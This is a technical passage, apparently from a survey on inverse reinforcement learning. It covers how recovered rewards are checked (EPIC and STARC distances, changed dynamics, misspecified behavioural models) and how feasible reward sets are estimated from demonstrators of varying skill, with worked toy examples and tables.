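Suppose one robot delivers parcels only upstairs and another only downstairs, and their owner considers them equally good. Kim and colleagues note that ranking methods don't apply here, because there is no strict preference to learn from. T-REX discarded pairs on which the crowd workers were evenly split. A modified version could treat a tie as evidence that the two total rewards are equal, which would imply that deliveries on both floors are worth the same. But a reward of zero or a penalty for every delivery would also fit the tie. Ranking either robot above one that delivers nothing would rule out both of these.

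IRLEED can combine the two robots' demonstrations, but it treats a lack of skill as a lack of interest. If the first robot seems to pursue weights of (2, 0) for upstairs and downstairs deliveries and the second (0, 2), the average is (1, 1), which is correct. Adding another upstairs specialist changes the average to (1.33, 0.67), making upstairs deliveries appear twice as valuable. The common reward therefore depends on how many specialists of each kind are in the data. Kim and colleagues prove that both ranking and maximum-entropy estimators can stay wrong by a fixed amount even when some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal.

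An earlier method, *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), lets each robot's skill vary from state to state. It can learn from the first robot upstairs and from the second downstairs, so it suits this case better than assigning each robot a single precision. But it returns a policy instead of a reward, so the owner can't use it to find out how much a delivery on either floor is worth.

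## Testing whether the recovered reward is right

In most of the experiments so far, researchers judged a recovered reward by training a new agent on it and scoring that agent on the true reward. A good score shows that the recovered reward is useful in one environment, but it can still be wrong. Researchers have other checks, but passing any of them is weaker evidence that the reward is right than it seems.

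| Check | Needs the true reward? | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new agent and score it | Yes | The reward works in this environment with this training method |
| Predict held-out actions | No | The reward and the behavioural model together describe the demonstrator |
| Measure the distance to the true reward | Yes | The reward ranks policies about correctly under the dynamics tested |
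| Change the environment, then train and score again | Yes | The reward doesn't depend on the old dynamics, at least for this change |

### Training a new agent

The retraining test scores the new agent on the true reward, which is known in benchmarks because their designers wrote it. Nobody knows the true reward behind intensive-care doctors' decisions, so the test can't be used there.

The test also doesn't separate errors in the reward from errors in training. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that a correct reward fails if the training algorithm can't optimise it, and that a wrong reward can pass. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A and passes the test, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

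Gleave and colleagues also used several learned rewards to train agents to steer a point around a wall to a goal, and scored the agents on the true reward. Two of the learned rewards came from AIRL, which trains a policy and a reward together.

| Reward | Policy learned alongside it | New agent, same maze | New agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
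| Learned from comparisons | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies AIRL learned alongside its rewards did as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on AIRL's final rewards did terribly, even in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these rewards are reasonable for the transitions AIRL's policy makes but misleading for those an untrained agent makes. The score of a policy learned alongside a reward is therefore weak evidence about that reward. The same caution applies when the new agent starts as a clone of the demonstrator, as in the robot tests by Jacq and colleagues.

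The last column also shows how large training error can be. With the wall moved, agents trained on comparisons scored 1.6 points higher than agents trained on the true reward. No reward can be more correct than the true one, so this difference must come from training.

### Predicting held-out actions

When the true reward is unknown, researchers often hold out some of the demonstrator's actions and check whether the learned reward predicts them. This tests the reward and the behavioural model together, so an error in one can cancel an error in the other. For example, an agent that maximises R acts exactly like an agent that minimises −R, so no number of held-out actions could show which reward is right.

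Choosing the simplest combination of reward and model doesn't solve this, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are known, and training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The observer could hold back some of those tasks and test the trained model by comparing the rewards it infers with the known ones. The result would apply to new tasks only if people behave similarly on them.

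A reward can also predict actions well while containing almost no information. The observer that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use for no-regret learners gives a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to everything else. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total regret from following this observer's recommendations is at most 1 more than the learner's own. Suppose three actions truly earn 1, 0.9 and 0. Once the learner settles on the best action, the observer gives them rewards of 1, 0 and 0. If the best action then becomes unavailable, the observer's reward doesn't show which of the other two is better.

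A demonstrator's action probabilities give more information about its reward than its actions alone. Skalse and Abate prove that if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, any reward that reproduces its exact probabilities under that model also ranks all policies correctly in the same environment. A reward that reproduces them only approximately may rank policies wrongly. For example, with β = 1 and a single state with two actions, rewards of 0.01 and 0 give the first action a probability of 50.25 per cent, while rewards of −0.01 and 0 give it 49.75 per cent. The two reward functions rank the actions in opposite orders, and telling them apart would take tens of thousands of recorded choices.

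Skalse and Abate prove that every behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward has this weakness. Their proof uses rewards very close to zero, which they think real agents are unlikely to have, so the result matters less for a demonstrator with strong preferences. Newer theory, such as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), measures imitation error and reward error separately.

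### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing the learned reward directly with the true one avoids training an agent. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because shaping and rescaling can change a reward's values without changing which policies are optimal. Gleave and colleagues therefore introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), and *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). Both convert each reward to a standard form that removes shaping, and then remove differences in scale.

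For one version of STARC, choose any reference policy, such as tossing a coin, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s under the reward R. The standard form is

C(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s).

C is how much better it is to take action a now than to follow the reference policy from the start. Shaping changes both parts of the comparison by the same amount, so it cancels. To compare two rewards, we put the values of C for each into one long list and divide each list by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares). Half the straight-line distance between the two scaled lists is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

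For the robot with two rooms, the reward recovered from one soft improvement had a correlation of exactly zero with the true reward. A robot that chooses its actions by coin toss has an expected return of 4.5 from the workshop and 5.5 from the dock under the true reward, and −7 from both under the recovered reward. But both rewards have the same standard form, 0.45 for actions that end in the dock and −0.45 for the others, so the STARC distance between them is 0.

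Skalse and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance between the learned and true rewards is small. The loss is the true return given up by choosing a policy that the learned reward ranks at least as high as another, as a share of the gap between the best and worst true returns. It is at most a constant times the distance for every such pair of policies, and at least a smaller constant times the distance for some pair.

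EPIC replaces V(s) with the average reward for moving from s to a randomly drawn state. It then finds the correlation ρ between the standard forms of the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). The standard form doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics, so Gleave and colleagues can bound the loss in untested environments, as long as the chosen transitions cover what the agents will do there. Skalse and colleagues object that this bound grows with the size of the reward, not with the gap between the best and worst returns. If the gap is small, the bound may not rule out even the worst policy.

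*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC for evaluating a learned reward on transitions unlike its training data, where the reward's values may be inaccurate. The paper proposes an alternative distance, DARD, that takes the dynamics into account. Skalse and colleagues compared EPIC, DARD and STARC on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the matching version of STARC.

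Estimates are much rougher in larger environments. Skalse and colleagues used sampling to estimate STARC distances, which range from 0 to 2, on Reacher, the simulated arm. Their estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90, when the correct distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with an extra target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is right, so such estimates can rank candidates, but a single estimate would be hard to interpret.

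The EPIC distance also depends on which transitions are used to compute it. In the maze, with transitions from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, the distance to the true reward was 0.03 and 0.06 for the two rewards that trained good agents, and 0.40 and 0.89 for AIRL's rewards. Gleave and colleagues then designed a reward, Mirage, that matches the true one except near a distant spot that gives more reward than the goal. Agents trained on it scored −30.4. Mirage's distance to the true reward was 0.40 with the mixture, but only 0.02 with random behaviour and almost zero with expert behaviour, because these behaviours, used alone, rarely or never reached that spot. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies how to compare rewards when the sample contains few of the possible transitions.

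The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that these distances still require the true reward, or at least data labelled with it. When neither is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards that different methods learned, and trusting the largest cluster. This is reasonable if the methods make independent mistakes, but methods that share a wrong behavioural model may agree on a wrong reward.

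### When the dynamics change

A reward can pass every check in the original environment and fail in a new one. Suppose that in state s, action a earns 0.5 and action b earns 0. While the observer is learning the reward, a leads to end state y and b leads to end state x, and neither end state adds any reward.

Adding f(s) − 0.9f(s′) to the reward gives the form of shaping that appears when an observer inverts a soft improvement. Let f be 0 in s and x, and 2 in y. The learned reward for a is then 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3, and for b it stays 0. Once the agent reaches y, it stays there and collects 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 at every step, worth 2 in total. Now suppose the destinations swap but the observer keeps the learned rewards.

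| | True total | Learned total, original destinations | Learned total, swapped destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | 0.5 | −1.3 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.5 | −1.3 + 0 = −1.3 |
| Action b | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

The learned reward ranks a, the correct choice, above b with the original destinations, but ranks b above a when the destinations are swapped. The penalty of 1.3 on a offset the value of y, but a no longer leads to y. The learned reward's STARC distance from the true reward is 0 with the original destinations and 1, the maximum, with the swapped ones. Skalse and colleagues recommend calculating the distance with the dynamics of the environment where the agent will work.

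EPIC can miss the same problem if its transitions come only from the original environment. For the two rooms as built, the EPIC distance between the true and recovered rewards is 0. The distance is 0.71 if the comparison weights every combination of state, action and next state equally, including choosing to stay in the workshop but ending up in the dock.

Storing a separate reward for each destination would prevent the error in the table only if the observer knew the reward for action a leading to x, which never happened during learning. Rewards that depend on the destination can also cause errors when the transition probabilities change only slightly. Suppose action b leads to y one time in a hundred and otherwise to x. Adding 99 to the reward for b leading to y, and subtracting 1 from the reward for b leading to x, leaves b's expected reward unchanged, so the observer can't detect the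 alteration from behaviour. If the chance of reaching y rises to two in a hundred, the same alteration adds 1 to b's expected reward, and b overtakes a.

Skalse and Abate prove that for any observed policy and any change in the transition probabilities, however small, the rewards that fit the policy include pairs that are as far apart as possible under the new dynamics. They prove the same for a change in the discount factor, except where actions have no effect on the next state. These theorems cover all possible rewards, so they don't show that a method with a short list of sensible features will fail. But the features, rather than the demonstrations, protect such a method.

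Watching the demonstrator in a second environment can help remove shaping from the recovered reward. Suppose we can calculate the difference between the two actions' totals from the demonstrator's action probabilities, as we can under the Boltzmann and entropy models. Let d be the reward for a minus the reward for b, and let v be how much more y is worth than x. In the original environment, a leads to y and b leads to x, so d + 0.9v = 0.5. Swapping the destinations gives d − 0.9v = 0.5. The only solution is d = 0.5 and v = 0, so the recovered reward contains no shaping.

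*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two environments can be enough in general if their dynamics differ sufficiently. Because demonstrations are expensive, its method chooses the environments in which the expert should demonstrate, with guarantees on how many demonstrations it needs. This tests a reward better than more demonstrations from the same environment would, but it assumes that the model of the expert's behaviour is correct.

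### When the behavioural model is wrong

Skalse and Abate call a model robust to an error if every reward it fits to the demonstrator's actual policy is equivalent to the true reward. Their weaker standard of equivalence requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| What the observer gets wrong | What stays right in the original environment |
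|---|---|
| β in the Boltzmann model, or the weight on entropy in the entropy model | The ranking of all policies |
| The exact form of the Boltzmann rule, when the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | The best policies |
| Anything, when the observer assumes optimality | No guarantee |
| The discount factor | No guarantee |
| The transition probabilities | No guarantee |

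An error in β or in the entropy weight only rescales the reward, as long as the true value is the same in every state within a task. The true value can differ between tasks, as it would for a person who takes more care when the stakes are high. No other error preserves the full ranking under these two models.

A wrong discount factor is harmful because it changes the value of delayed rewards. Suppose action a gives an immediate reward of −8.5 and leads to state y, where every step gives a reward of 1, while action b gives no immediate reward and leads to state x, where every reward is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards in y are worth 9 at the moment of choice, so a is better than b by 0.5. With 0.89, they are worth 8.09, so a is worse by 0.41. If the demonstrator uses 0.89 but the observer assumes 0.9, the observer will see the demonstrator prefer b and must infer that the immediate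 reward for a or the rewards in y are lower than they really are. An agent trained on the inferred reward with a discount factor of 0.9 will choose b, although a is better under the true reward.

Using a different discount factor for the new agent does not generally solve the problem. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the guarantee fails whichever factor the designer chooses. They also show that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can leave the learned reward about half the maximum STARC distance from the true one.

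These are worst cases. In the two rooms, suppose an observer inverts the robot's soft improvement with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. After undoing the shaping, the observer finds that the dock's reward is 1.8 higher than the workshop's, when the true difference is 1, but the best policy is unchanged. A wrong discount factor does more damage when a large immediate cost almost balances a large delayed benefit, which is common in medicine and investment.

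Errors in the dynamics are easy to make without noticing, and leaving out the state that follows the end of an episode may explain the failure on Hopper.

### A wrongly modelled learner

An observer who doesn't know that a demonstrator is still learning may treat it as Boltzmann-rational. Under Skalse and Abate's condition, the observer can still find the best policy if the learner already takes the best actions most often. But the best actions here are those that would be best if the agent acted perfectly afterwards, while a learner's choices reflect how well it can act now.

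Suppose a learner chooses between two doors, each leading to a room with two buttons, and the task ends when it presses one. Behind door a, both buttons give a reward of 1. Behind door b, one button gives 3 and the other gives −3. With γ = 0.9, door a is worth 0.9 whichever button the learner presses. Door b is worth 2.7 to a learner that presses the better button, but 0 to one that makes every choice uniformly at random. After one soft improvement with a temperature of 1, a learner that started out random takes door a 71 per cent of the time.

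A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 concludes that door a is better by 0.9, even for an agent that acts perfectly. An agent trained on the resulting reward takes door a and earns 0.9 instead of 2.7. An observer who knows about the earlier coin tossing and inverts the soft improvement gets the right answer from the same behaviour.

After one more improvement, the learner has mastered the buttons and takes door b 76 per cent of the time, so the Boltzmann observer now finds the best policy too. The risk is greatest early in learning, and an observer can't tell from a single policy how far the learner has got.

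A learner that is still improving allows a test that a fixed demonstrator doesn't. After the first improvement, the soft-improvement observer predicts that the learner will switch to door b, while the Boltzmann observer predicts no change. Recording one more batch would show which is right. Caliskan and colleagues proposed this check, but it tests the behavioural model more than the reward, since shaped versions of the same reward all lead to the same predicted next policy.

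## One reward or the whole set of compatible rewards

Every method so far chooses one reward, although many others fit the same behaviour equally well. Other methods turn each fact about a demonstrator into a condition on the reward and return the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that meets all the conditions. A condition can specify how good a demonstrator is without modelling how it chooses its actions, so these methods can use weaker assumptions. But training an agent still requires picking a reward from the set.

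### The explicit form of the set

When the demonstrator is an optimal expert, a reward belongs to the set if no action is ever worth more than the expert's own. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues turned this test into a formula in 2021, which Poiani and colleagues restate. A reward is feasible exactly when it has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a),

where V can be any function of the state, and ζ is zero for the expert's actions and zero or positive for all others. V(s) turns out to be the expert's expected return from s, and ζ(s, a) is the loss from taking action a once and following the expert afterwards. The terms in V are shaping. So we can build every feasible reward by starting from zero, adding any shaping we like, and subtracting a penalty from the actions the expert avoids.

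For the robot with two rooms, the true reward has V = 9 in the workshop and V = 10 in the dock, and ζ = 0.9 both for staying in the workshop and for leaving the dock. The reward for staying in the workshop, for example, is 9 − 0.9 × 9 − 0.9 = 0. The observer doesn't know the two values of V or the two values of ζ. These four unknowns determine the four rewards, so the set of compatible rewards has four dimensions, as many as the space of all rewards.

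Assuming a behavioural model makes the set of compatible rewards much smaller. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares the sets for three models. If the expert follows the Boltzmann or the entropy model with a known temperature, its action probabilities determine the loss from every action, and only the value function V remains free, with one unknown per state. This is the shaping ambiguity from earlier sections.

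### Adding demonstrators with known bounds

Poiani and colleagues keep the optimal expert and add several sub-optimal demonstrators. For each one, the observer knows a number ξ such that the demonstrator's expected return is within ξ of the expert's from every starting state. The penalties ζ make this easy to express, because a demonstrator's gap is the discounted total of the penalties it incurs. The new condition is

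Σ d(s, a)ζ(s, a) ≤ ξ for every starting state,

where d is the demonstrator's occupancy measure from that state. The condition is linear in ζ, so it is cheap to check.

The ditherer's occupancy for staying in the workshop is 0.91, so its bound requires 0.91ζ ≤ ξ for that action. The true ζ of 0.9 gives the gap of 0.82, and if ξ were 0.9, ζ could be at most 0.99. The ditherer never leaves the dock, so its bound doesn't limit the penalty for leaving.

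In the simplest example, the expert takes action A₁, the other demonstrator takes A₂, and both then behave identically. If the rewards r₁ and r₂ for these actions lie between 0 and 1, each pair (r₁, r₂) is a point in a square of area 1. The expert's choice implies r₁ ≥ r₂, which leaves half the square. If the other demonstrator's gap is at most 0.5, then r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0.5, which removes a triangle of area 0.125 and leaves 0.375. A bound of 0.1 would leave 0.095.

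The drop in area overstates how much the observer has learned. The bound of 0.5 excludes the pair (1, 0), but (0.5, 0) is still allowed and ranks all policies in the same order. Scaling a reward down shrinks every gap, so any reward that fits the expert has a smaller copy that also meets the bounds. Upper bounds restrict the ranking of policies only if something else fixes the scale, such as the engineer knowing what one delivery is worth.

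Lower bounds are more informative in this respect. Poiani and colleagues show that their theory also covers demonstrators known to fall short by at least some amount. If we know that A₂ falls short by between 0.25 and 0.5, the area of the compatible set shrinks to about 0.16, and the set excludes the zero reward and every other reward that produces a tie.

A poor demonstrator adds no information about the reward if it behaves exactly like the expert. It also adds none if its bound is at least 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for the robot, because no gap can be larger than that when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The most useful demonstrator behaves differently from the expert but is known to perform almost as well.

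### Where the bounds could come from

Poiani and colleagues derive bounds for three situations in which nobody knows the reward. In the first, the demonstrator is optimal for the expert's reward but has a different discount factor γ′. Its gap is then at most

2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

With γ = 0.9, this gives 1.8 for a demonstrator that uses a discount factor of 0.89, but an uninformative 10 for one that uses 0.8.

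In the second situation, the demonstrator is optimal for the same reward under different transition probabilities. The bound is 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest total difference in those probabilities after any action, so the multiplier is 180 when γ = 0.9. If the demonstrator practised in a building where the door jammed on more than about 3 per cent of attempts, the bound would exceed 10.

The third situation is a demonstrator whose action probabilities are close to the expert's in every state.

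None of these bounds seems to make the best use of the knowledge behind it. An observer who knows that a demonstrator is optimal for a discount factor of 0.89 can require that the reward make the demonstrator optimal for that discount factor. Every reward that meets this requirement also meets the bound, so the requirement is at least as strong. The third bound is meant to hold for every reward, so it can't exclude any. A useful bound has to come from outside the model, perhaps from a racing team's lap records, and only if lap times are a fair measure of what the professional drivers are trying to achieve.

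### The cost in samples

The observer also has to estimate the policies and the transition probabilities. In Poiani and colleagues' analysis, it can query any state and action, and each query returns a next state and one action from every demonstrator. They measure the error by the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any reward in either set lies from the nearest reward in the other. With S states and A actions, and a probability δ of failure, some problems require a number of queries of at least the order of

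SA(S + ln(1/δ)) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

to reach an error of ε. This is the cost with the expert alone, so extra demonstrators never make the worst case cheaper.

Demonstrators who act at random can increase the number of samples needed. Let π_min be the smallest nonzero probability with which any sub-optimal demonstrator takes an action, and let q be the largest bound divided by π_min. When q is below 1, some problems need at least on the order of q²S ln(1/δ)/(ε²π_min) samples. For a fixed q, this minimum is ten times larger if the rarest action occurs once in a thousand visits to a state than if it occurs once in a hundred. In the ditherer's condition, for example, the cap on ζ is the bound divided by the occupancy, and a small occupancy is hard to estimate accurately enough to divide by.

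Sampling every state and action equally often achieves these limits, up to logarithmic factors, when every bound is at most π_min. But the observer has to know π_min in advance to decide how many samples to take.

### Doing without an expert

Kim and colleagues do not assume an optimal expert. Each demonstrator k has a bound ε_k on its suboptimality gap, and the set contains every reward under which all demonstrators meet their bounds. To give the bounds a scale, they require rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. They also scale occupancies to sum to 1, so returns are averages per step.

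A linear program can test whether a reward is compatible with the demonstrations by checking whether some state values v satisfy two constraints. The first is the Bellman condition, v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state and action, which makes v at least as high as the best possible return. The second is that the average of (1 − γ)v over the starting states exceeds each demonstrator k's return by no more than ε_k.

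To test this on the two delivery robots, one working upstairs and one downstairs, suppose that at each step a parcel appears on one of the two floors with equal probability, and the robot delivers it or leaves it. The true reward is 0.5 for a delivery on either floor and 0 for leaving a parcel. The best policy earns 0.5 per step. Each robot delivers only on its own floor and earns 0.25, which is 0.25 less than the best policy, so both get a bound of 0.25.

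The downstairs specialist's bound excludes a reward given only for upstairs deliveries, because that robot would lose 0.5 per step under it. The upstairs specialist's bound excludes a reward given only for downstairs deliveries. But neither bound excludes a reward of 0.5 for each delivery to either floor. Each robot delivers half the parcels it sees, so it would lose 0.25 per step under this reward too.

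### The recovery theorems

A new demonstrator can only remove rewards from the set. Kim and colleagues prove that it removes at least one exactly when its bound is smaller than its largest gap under any reward still in the set. A simpler sufficient condition is that the bound is smaller than the share of time the demonstrator spends on state-action pairs nobody had visited, divided by the number of pairs already visited. If the upstairs specialist comes first, two pairs have already been visited and the downstairs specialist spends all its time on new ones, so any bound below 0.5 guarantees that at least one reward is removed.

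They measure the remaining error by the largest gap that the truly best policy has under any reward in the set. Their first recovery theorem covers demonstrators who together come close to the best policy. For any mixture of the demonstrators, the error is at most the total difference between the mixture's occupancies and those of the best policy, plus the average of the demonstrators' bounds, weighted by their shares of the mixture. Every mixture of the two specialists differs from the best policy by 1, so the limit is 1.25. Since no gap can exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing here.

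The second theorem doesn't need a near-optimal mixture. Consider any wrong reward, under which the best policy has a gap of more than δ. The theorem requires a demonstrator and a reference reward with these properties:

- The best policy is optimal for the reference reward.
- The demonstrator's gap under the reference reward is within δ of its bound.
- Switching from the reference reward to the wrong one increases the best policy's lead over the demonstrator.

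Under the wrong reward, the demonstrator's gap equals the best policy's gap plus the best policy's lead over the demonstrator. The best policy's gap is more than δ and its lead is more than ε_k − δ, so the demonstrator's gap exceeds its bound of ε_k, which rules out the wrong reward. If this holds for every wrong reward, the remaining error is at most δ.

The two specialists don't meet the requirement, but a slightly better team can at least rule out a reward for leaving parcels undelivered. Suppose there are three floors, a delivery is worth 1/3, and each of three robots neglects a different floor. Each robot has a gap of 1/9 under the true reward but would have a gap of 2/9 under the reward for leaving parcels, so the bounds exclude that reward even though no robot is optimal.

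However, recovery can't be exact while every bound is above zero. Every policy has a gap of zero under a constant reward, so adding a little of any other reward produces only small gaps, which the bounds allow. In the two-floor example, a reward of 0.26 for leaving a parcel and 0.24 for delivering it gives each specialist a gap of 0.01. The best policy's gap under this reward is only 0.02, which barely counts as an error, but an agent trained on this reward would never deliver anything. Exact recovery therefore needs at least one demonstrator known to be optimal. Without one, the observer has to avoid nearly constant rewards when choosing from the set.

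### Where ranking and maximum entropy stay wrong

Kim and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy and ranking estimators can stay wrong. Their proofs use two single-state problems in which the first theorem guarantees a tiny error.

In the maximum-entropy case there are two actions, and the first is better. One demonstrator takes it 95 per cent of the time and has a bound of 0.05, while several others always take the second action and have a bound of 1. If the estimator gives everyone a precision of 1, three of these others are enough for it to assign the whole reward to the second action. In the feasible set, the good demonstrator's bound means that the second action's reward can exceed the first's by at most 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, however many bad demonstrators there are.

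The proof allows the precisions to depend on the bounds because, at any fixed positive precision, enough bad demonstrators will outweigh the good one. The proof doesn't cover IRLEED, which estimates the precisions from the recordings.

The ranking case has three actions. One demonstrator always takes the first, which is best. Two others take the first action 1 per cent of the time and the second the rest of the time, and a fourth always takes the third. The ranking places each of the first three demonstrators above the fourth. The most likely reward is 1 for the second action and 0 for the other two, because the higher-ranked demonstrator usually takes the second action in two of the three comparisons.

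This result is less damaging because the ranking omits the most important comparison. If someone also ranks the perfect demonstrator above the two mediocre ones, the same estimator gives the whole reward to the first action. The feasible-set method is given the perfect demonstrator's bound of zero, which is enough to settle the question. The proof therefore shows that a bound can contain information missing from an incomplete ranking, but it doesn't show that rankings are a worse kind of evidence.

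### What a learner's improvement adds to the set

A learning history also produces conditions of this kind. If the observer knows only that the learner's policy at step t + 1 earned more than its policy at step t, the reward must satisfy

Σ r(s, a)[d_{t+1}(s, a) − d_t(s, a)] > 0.

where d_t is the occupancy measure of the policy at step t. This keeps the rewards on one side of a plane through the zero reward, which is a half-space. Each improvement supplies one half-space, and some supply nothing new. The robot's two improvements between Monday and Wednesday, for example, both reduce to the dock being worth more than the workshop.

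No finite number of half-spaces can identify the reward. If the true reward satisfies every strict inequality, so does every reward close enough to it. The set of compatible rewards therefore keeps all its dimensions, of which there are four for the robot.

A model of how the learner improves replaces these inequalities with equations. Inverting one soft policy improvement step determines the reward up to shaping. If the robot's reward depends only on the room, the half-space gives y > x, while the inversion gives y − x = 1. This extra precision comes entirely from the assumed update rule and is lost if that rule is wrong, whereas the half-space is wrong only if the learner got worse.

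Knowing the size of an improvement would give something in between. Kim and colleagues let the observer add the condition that one demonstrator beats another by at least a stated margin, and the margins add up along a chain. If Tuesday's return was at least 5 above Monday's and Wednesday's at least 0.5 above Tuesday's, the best and worst policies differ in return by at least 5.5 under every remaining reward. That excludes constant and nearly constant rewards, but the observer couldn't get the margins from the learning log alone.

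### Estimating the set from a fixed log

A batch of recorded data may not be enough to determine the feasible set, because whether the expert's action is best depends on where the other actions lead, and the data may not include those transitions. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, therefore estimate two sets that bound the true one from inside and outside. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal whatever the unrecorded transitions are. The outer set contains the rewards that make it optimal under at least one possibility for them. Their method also requires the expert to be optimal only in states it reaches, since the data doesn't include what it would do elsewhere.

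Suppose the robot's log covers everything except leaving the dock. Let the workshop's rewards be 0, the reward for staying in the dock 1, and the reward for leaving it m. Staying in the dock forever is worth 10. Leaving actually leads to the workshop, so it is worth m + 8.1, and the expert is optimal as long as m is at most 1.9. But the log doesn't rule out that the door returns the robot to the dock, in which case leaving would be worth m + 9 and m could be at most 1. The inner set therefore includes values of m up to 1, and the outer set includes values up to 1.9. The log doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the values in between are compatible.

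Lazzati and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a bitter lesson. If the log comes only from a deterministic expert, every reward in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in that state. A reward under which the expert gives up immediate reward for a later benefit can therefore never be certain to fit. This brings the method close to behavioural cloning, and the remedy is again a second log from a more exploratory policy.

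Their first algorithm, IRLO, puts the estimated policy and transition probabilities into the definitions of the two sets. With limited data the estimates contain errors, so the true set may not lie between the resulting sets. The second, PIRLO, considers every transition model that is plausible given the data. It removes doubtful rewards from the inner set and adds them to the outer set, so that with high probability the true set lies between the two.

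The guarantee adds a term to the bound on the number of trajectories. This term grows with the sixth power of the number of steps in an episode, so doubling the episode length can multiply it by 64. Checking one reward takes only polynomial time, though, which makes PIRLO useful for testing other methods. It classifies any proposed reward as almost certainly compatible, almost certainly incompatible, or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues tried it on highway driving data with rewards that people could interpret.

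At about the same time, Zhao, Wang and Bai kept the older requirement that the expert be optimal in every state. They guarantee a nearly optimal expert when the policy that produced the log is close enough to the expert's. Kim, Zhang and colleagues analysed a linear-programming version in 2024. Poiani and colleagues left open the offline problem with sub-optimal demonstrators, which the 2026 method by Kim and colleagues addresses. But that method drops the conditions for which it has no data, so it can accept rewards that the true transitions would exclude, and it has no inner set for identifying which rewards are safe.

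### Comparing the two aims

| | One reward | Feasible reward set |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A reward for training an agent | Conditions for testing any reward |
| What the observer must know | How the demonstrator, learner or ranker behaves | That an expert is optimal, or how far each demonstrator may fall short |
| Result of a mistaken assumption | A wrong reward | A set that may omit the true reward |
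| Main use | Planning and prediction | Checking rewards and finding what is still undecided |
| Cost | Fitting a model, often with repeated searches for policies | A linear program for small problems, an approximation for large ones |

The weaker assumptions on the right are not always easier to satisfy. Few people could state a demonstrator's maximum loss in units of a reward that nobody has written down. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown bounds, starting loose and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This is workable if there is an independent way to measure performance, which single-reward methods also lack.

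A mistaken bound may also go unnoticed. Constant rewards satisfy every upper bound, so a set built only from upper bounds is never empty, even when the bounds contradict one another. Lower bounds and known margins can produce an empty set, and the observer then at least knows that something is wrong.

### A planner needs one reward

The strongest argument for learning a single reward is that an agent can't be trained on a set of rewards, so anyone who estimates the set eventually has to choose one reward from it. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximises the difference between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy, which they know or assume to be much worse than the demonstrators.

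For the two delivery specialists, a natural baseline is a robot that leaves every parcel undelivered. The chosen reward is then 0.5 for a delivery on either floor. Adding a second upstairs specialist doesn't change this, because the bounds stop either floor's reward from growing. IRLEED's common reward, by contrast, shifted towards upstairs deliveries. But the result depends on accurate bounds. If each bound were 0.3 instead of 0.25, adding the second upstairs specialist would change the rewards to 0.6 upstairs and 0.4 downstairs.

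The baseline matters as much as the bounds, because the set also contained a reward for leaving parcels and only the baseline excluded it. Kim and colleagues suggest using a uniformly random policy when there is no natural baseline. Here that policy would deliver half the parcels on each floor, the same as the two specialists' average, so the rule couldn't distinguish between the rewards in the set.

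They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each of which moves the agent to another cell. In one series, each new demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. In the other, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and the twentieth was optimal. The figures report the gap of the truly best policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

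| Demonstrators | Method | Gap with 1 demonstrator | Gap with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Increasing skill | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing skill | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

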